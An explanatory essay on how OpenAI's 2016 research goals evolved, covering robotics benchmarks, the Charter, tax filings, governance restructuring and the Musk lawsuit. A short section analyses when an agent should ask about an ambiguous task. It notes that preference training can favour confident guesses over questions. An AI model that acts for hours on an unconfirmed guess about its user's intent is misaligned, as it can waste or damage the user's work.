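Not everyone foresaw this outcome. Greg Brockman testified on 5 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission, that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid". According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Musk also told its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job of it". Brockman said the remarks made the other founders worry that Musk lacked the patience to run the company. Musk was suing Brockman's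 side, so Brockman had an interest in portraying him as a poor judge of AI. Musk may also have been right about the model itself, since language models were very weak when the conversations took place almost a decade earlier, but mistaken in judging the method by its first results.

### Asking when a task is ambiguous

OpenAI also wanted its language agent to ask about ambiguous tasks. This is a separate skill from following instructions, because an agent that carries out tasks well can still misunderstand which task it was given.

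Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table, on which there are dirty plates and a pile of papers. The robot has to notice that the instruction may or may not cover the papers, and decide whether the difference is important enough for a question. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c is the cost of interrupting the person. If the robot has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a mistake takes ten minutes to put right and a question costs one minute of the person's attention, the expected cost of guessing is two minutes and the robot should ask. At a 5 per cent chance it should guess. But if a wrong guess sends the only copy of a contract to the recycling, it should ask even when it is almost sure.

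The rule assumes that the robot can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which is the hard part. A model that does not detect the second meaning will set p at zero and never ask a clarifying question. Training on preferences may make this worse. If people compare single replies, a complete answer can look more helpful than a question, and the person judging it is not affected by a misunderstanding.

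OpenAI has written the requirement into its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told models to ask instead of guessing when a user in a live conversation made a clearly ambiguous request, but to avoid questions when their output went straight into another program, with no one there to answer. The exception is sensible for a program that fills in a form, but much riskier for an agent that works alone for hours, because it can do a lot of work based on one wrong assumption.

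### Language models begin to control robots

OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and formed a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. OpenAI then tried to produce the data it had lacked. By January 2026, about 100 people were working in shifts to collect robot data at a laboratory in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng.

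In October 2026 Altman confirmed that OpenAI was developing a humanoid robot and said, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027" (*OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*, 2026). He expected it to take several more years for humanoids to become common on the streets, and he considered the robot's body less important than its "brain". OpenAI now plans to supply both, whereas in 2016 it had meant to buy a robot and supply only the brain.

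By then a general model had done part of the brain's work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for tasks such as writing, programming and using a computer, and it was unusually good at three-dimensional design. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the result after five attempts "astonishingly good".

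In a study by the chip company Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time on a simulated test of handling objects, against 51.0 per cent for specialised robot models, as O’Shei (2026) noted in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*. The model achieved that score with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and scored 66.3 per cent without it, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*.

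On 13 November OpenAI confirmed to Fortune that it had disbanded the separate robotics team. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers had moved to the main research organisation under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied robotics staff to Brockman's Applied group. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up its robotics work and was still committed to general-purpose robots. The humanoid project continues, with the demonstration planned for 2027. OpenAI's robotics job advertisements were still online two days after the confirmation.

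OpenAI explained that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, much as Zaremba had suggested in 2021. They changed course when general models proved able to control robots directly. Financial pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible public share offering, and Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests". The two explanations are compatible, since a separate team is easier to cut when another team's model can do its job.

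O'Shei doubts that a large model in a distant data centre can replace a robot's own software. Signals take time to travel, connections fail, and a factory robot needs control and safety systems that work without a network. But slow thinking in the cloud could be combined with fast control on the robot. In Anthropic's tests of models older than GPT-6 Astra, the models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that was already trained.

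### Can a robot do the housework?

The humanoid test that comes closest to goal 2 had mixed results. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. A model had five practice attempts at each, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

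OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. But 30 of the 61 successes came from playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model did badly on the most familiar chores. Together they left only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The instructions were clear, so the test did not show whether a model would ask about an ambiguous one.

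Tests on physical robots show fast progress from a low level. The robotics company XDOF's benchmark has 16 tasks for two-armed robots, each run 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time in November, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to spread out a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位).

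Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, calculated that at this pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

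Homes are harder than test benches because they are cluttered and unpredictable. The best evidence of unaided work there comes from Figure, which tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they succeeded 56 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a version that Figure trained without its data on human behaviour. The comparison supports Zaremba's view that data was the obstacle. But the robots are still far from dependable. If each job has a 56 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, a robot will finish three jobs in a row less than one time in five. Figure also ran the test itself and had reason to present the results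 favourably.

Household robots that people can already buy or hire still rely on human operators. Tau Robotics offered a humanoid housekeeper in San Francisco for $30 an hour. A customer thought it did a solid job, but De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, found that a person was controlling it remotely. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators controlling it at first. In October, an operator in a virtual-reality headset was still steering it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This arrangement lets a stranger see into the customer's home.

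NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, so hardware is probably not the main obstacle. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. OpenAI had also said in 2016 that learning algorithms lacked reliability. On 3 December 2026, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks that robots were starting to master.

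## From the four goals to the Charter and AGI

OpenAI's June 2016 post refers to "safe AI" and to a "long-term goal" that it does not define, but it never uses the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Less than two years later, AGI was the central term of the Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, which did not mention the robot, the games or the metric.

### The goals on a tax form

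On 1 September 2016, ten weeks after the post, OpenAI applied to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, for recognition as a charity. According to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, OpenAI listed the post's games, robot and language goals, and kept the phrase "follow complex instructions in natural language" for the language goal.

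OpenAI also made firmer promises to the IRS than it had in the post. It said it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or ..." and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations. It would release its software under open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the code. But it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property, which left it with something to sell if its plans changed. The IRS granted the exemption on 3 November.

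The founders had hedged on openness from the start. In its certificate of incorporation from December 2015, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", without explaining when that would be. In its *Initial Registration Form*, which reached the attorney general of California with the certificate in August 2017, OpenAI still wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

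A US charity also describes its mission in a yearly tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether the charity is keeping to its purpose. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. The first two returns repeat the post's sentence about sharing plans and capabilities almost exactly, but add the word "openly".

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
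|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; openly share plans and capabilities |
| 2018 | OpenAI drops the sentence about a larger community and open sharing |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
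| 2022 | The AI is now to benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission statement only in 2022, although every filing before 2024 mentioned safe AI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote incorrectly that the word had been in all of those filings. The 2024 edit removed "safely" and the phrase about financial return, which OpenAI had kept through five years of running a for-profit company.

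### One letter on the "About" page

OpenAI changed the wording of its mission on its website before it did so in its tax returns. An undated "About" page reused the mission sentence from the post but replaced "AI" with "AGI", so the mission became "to build safe AGI" and distribute AGI's benefits widely and evenly. The page probably dates from the second half of 2017, because it gives a full-time staff of 60 and OpenAI had 55 people in July 2017. The mission was still to build "safe AI" in March 2017, according to a text by the funder Open Philanthropy (2017) that OpenAI's staff had reviewed.

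In 2016, "AI" could mean a translation program or a floor-cleaning robot, while nobody had yet built AGI. OpenAI predicted on the page that the first AGIs would have far more impact than any earlier AI. It wanted to be at the forefront of research to "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". It also expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons. It had not mentioned such processes in the post.

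### What the Charter kept and dropped

In April 2018 OpenAI published the Charter, which it described as a strategy it had refined "over the past two years", so its work on the Charter dated back to about the time of the post.

| | Post, June 2016 | Charter, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Build safe AI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, by building it or by helping others to do so |
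| Benefits | "As widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "For the benefit of all", without unduly concentrating power |
| Capability | Develop general learning algorithms for more capable agents | Be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" |
| Projects | Household robot, language agent, games agent | None |
| Measure of progress | A living metric | None |
| Rivals | DeepMind, as an inspiration | Assist a safer project that is closer to AGI |
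| Openness | Share plans and capabilities along the way | Publish most research now, but less in future |

The Charter kept the commitment to share the benefits but dropped the word "evenly". A technology that made a few people immensely rich and everyone else slightly better off would benefit all of humanity without spreading its benefits evenly. OpenAI also gave a new reason for working at the frontier, arguing that it could not deal with AGI's effects on society through "policy and safety advocacy alone".

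The missing projects are not surprising, since the Charter is a statement of principles rather than a research plan, and the robotics and Dota 2 teams carried on. The missing metric is more awkward, because OpenAI was still interested in measurement. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), given to Congress on 18 April by OpenAI's strategy and communications director, has AI measurement and forecasting as one of its three main topics. The Charter also contains a pledge that depends on measuring progress, which is that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

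OpenAI made this pledge because it feared a race in which nobody would have time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. It would have to decide just when it had the most to lose by admitting either. Without an agreed measure, it could also dispute the odds for a long time.

In the Charter, OpenAI still counted publishing most of its research as a public good, but it expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Sutskever had privately predicted in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, so the Charter made public what at least some of the founders already expected when they signed the post.

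### Success as paid work

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2016 metric was to judge an agent by how well it achieved its user's intended goal. The same system can rate very differently under the two standards.

Few people play games for a living, and most clean their own homes without pay. A system could therefore count as AGI without meeting the robot or games goals, if it did enough other work. Language is much harder to leave out, because many jobs consist largely of reading, writing and following instructions.

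The economic definition also addresses how much each task should count, which the metric left open. Prices and wages can set the weights instead of researchers. But "most" remains ambiguous. Suppose office work makes up 40 per cent of an economy's working hours and 55 per cent of its pay. A system that outperforms people at all office work and no manual work would be AGI measured by pay, but not by hours. Prices also change as machines improve. If software can do a company's accounts for almost nothing, accounting's share of the economy shrinks and the share of jobs that machines still do badly grows. The threshold may therefore become harder to reach as systems approach it.

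A larger change is that the Charter's definition of AGI omits the user's intention, and with it the safety requirement built into the 2016 metric. A system can therefore be AGI and still be dangerous, which is why OpenAI had to write of "safe and beneficial AGI". In *The OpenAI Mission*, a March 2019 blog post, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company" and listed goals "misspecified by its operator" among its risks.

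There is a good argument for keeping ability and safety apart. If "intelligence" already meant doing what the user wants, a powerful system with the wrong aims would score as unintelligent, and a laboratory watching only that score might miss the danger. Paid work is also a broader test than a set of simulators the laboratory picked itself. Its weakness as a replacement for the metric is that it describes only an end point, so a researcher in 2018 could not use it to tell whether this month's agent was better than last month's.

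### The promise about governance

OpenAI said in June 2016 that it was working on its governance structure and would share its thoughts "later this year". It is unclear whether it did. The 2016 record consists of legal documents, including bylaws that took effect on 4 January, before the post. The bylaws allow for up to seven directors and make them the organisation's only members, with the sole right to elect directors and amend the bylaws, so the board answered to itself within the limits of charity law. They cover matters such as meetings, committees and conflicts of interest, and contain no rules specific to AI.

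The work was still going on in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis in 2015 on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be safer. By 2017 it no longer saw a clear disagreement, since OpenAI's more recent publications were consistent with that view.

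The Charter supplied principles but hardly any procedures. Those came in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing and staff. The nonprofit's board would control the company under these rules:

- The company's main legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter, and investors and employees signed agreements that this came before their financial interests.
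- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time.
- Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote.
- Each investor's return had a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so $10 million could earn at most $1 billion.

Nearly three years after the post, this was a substantial answer to the question OpenAI had raised in 2016. It also departed from the tax application, although OpenAI still said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products.

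OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. Its *Our structure* describes how the company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider interests other than its shareholders'. Investors now hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, started with 26 per cent, Microsoft had roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest.

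The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them, so Gioino confused shares with votes in writing that the nonprofit had ceded 74 per cent of its control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, acknowledged in its *November update* that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. It thought that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than the structure's legal terms. One reason for caution is that largely the same people supervised and ran the company. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, though one was due to give up that seat within a year.

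### Same mission or broken promise?

OpenAI maintains that its purpose has not changed. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press in 2024 that the company's mission and goals had stayed constant, while how it pursued them had evolved with the technology. She said OpenAI believed products that help people solve problems were the best way to accomplish the mission, and that it offered many of them free. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, on the 2025 restructuring, also says that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission."

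This claim is wrong if taken literally, because OpenAI's early statements concern "digital intelligence" and "safe AI", and the AGI wording came later. It is fair as a claim about the broad aim, since every OpenAI tax return mentions benefit to humanity. OpenAI also warned in the post that details might change, and its 2015 certificate made open source conditional.

An aim as broad as benefiting humanity rules out very little. OpenAI gave up several commitments that outsiders could check much more easily, including open sharing and the promise to stay out of commercial products. The Charter still commits OpenAI to safety, but the official mission no longer mentions it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who drew attention to the 2024 tax return, argues that without safety in the mission "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

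OpenAI has also given different reasons for becoming less open. In the Charter, it cited safety and security. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, its side said it had removed the open-source aim from its founding document to avoid speeding up competitors. These reasons overlap if OpenAI thinks a careless competitor would be dangerous, but any company would prefer not to help its competitors, whatever it thought about safety.

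Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. He sought $150 billion in damages and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure. His lawyer, Steve Molo, told the jury that Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm as long as it supported the nonprofit, and that OpenAI had abandoned its mission when it lifted the caps. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, had wanted a for-profit company under his own control in 2017, and had since founded a for-profit competitor, xAI. That history weakens Musk's credibility as a defender of nonprofit research, but it does not show that OpenAI kept its promises to the public.

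The court did not decide between the two accounts. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested he would find it difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

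### New principles, and a new list of goals

On 26 April, three weeks before the verdict, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by its chief executive with five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Some reporters treated it as a new edition of the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, wrote of "both versions" and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) likewise describes Altman as "rewriting" the company's principles.

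There is little evidence that the new principles replaced the Charter. Altman did not mention the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June. The new statement omits the pledge to assist a rival, but that omission does not cancel the pledge in the Charter. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is a much looser commitment, with no trigger and no duty to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so OpenAI would have to announce it if it no longer considered itself bound by the 2018 pledge.

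The reporters also saw a retreat from AGI, which Altman named only twice, against twelve times in the Charter. It did not last. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, put AGI back at the centre of OpenAI's plans. They set three main goals:

- build an automated AI researcher, which would do more and more of the research process while remaining under human direction
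- accelerate the economy, and work to ensure that the gains are widely shared
- give everyone on Earth a personal AGI

The automated researcher is the closest to the 2016 projects, which were a way to develop better learning algorithms. OpenAI now wants a system that can itself help find such algorithms. Altman and Pachocki believe that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside staff may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. They also argue that people will need this help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

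The economic goal has OpenAI directly pursue what the Charter used as a measure. OpenAI could have shown in 2016 that one agent had learned to play a hundred games. Showing that it has made an economy grow faster will be much harder, since growth also depends on governments, other companies and luck. Altman and Pachocki set no growth target and no test of whether the gains are shared widely enough.

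The personal AGI is a new form of the 2016 promise to distribute AI's benefits "widely and evenly", and it returns to the idea of a user, who would employ the system "in whatever way they choose". It is hard to reconcile with the Charter's definition of AGI, because if a personal AGI can outperform its owner at most paid work, then giving one to everybody also gives every employer a substitute for most employees. Altman and Pachocki reject that outcome, writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. But they do not redefine AGI, so it is unclear whether they are promising everyone the system described in the 2018 Charter or a very capable assistant.
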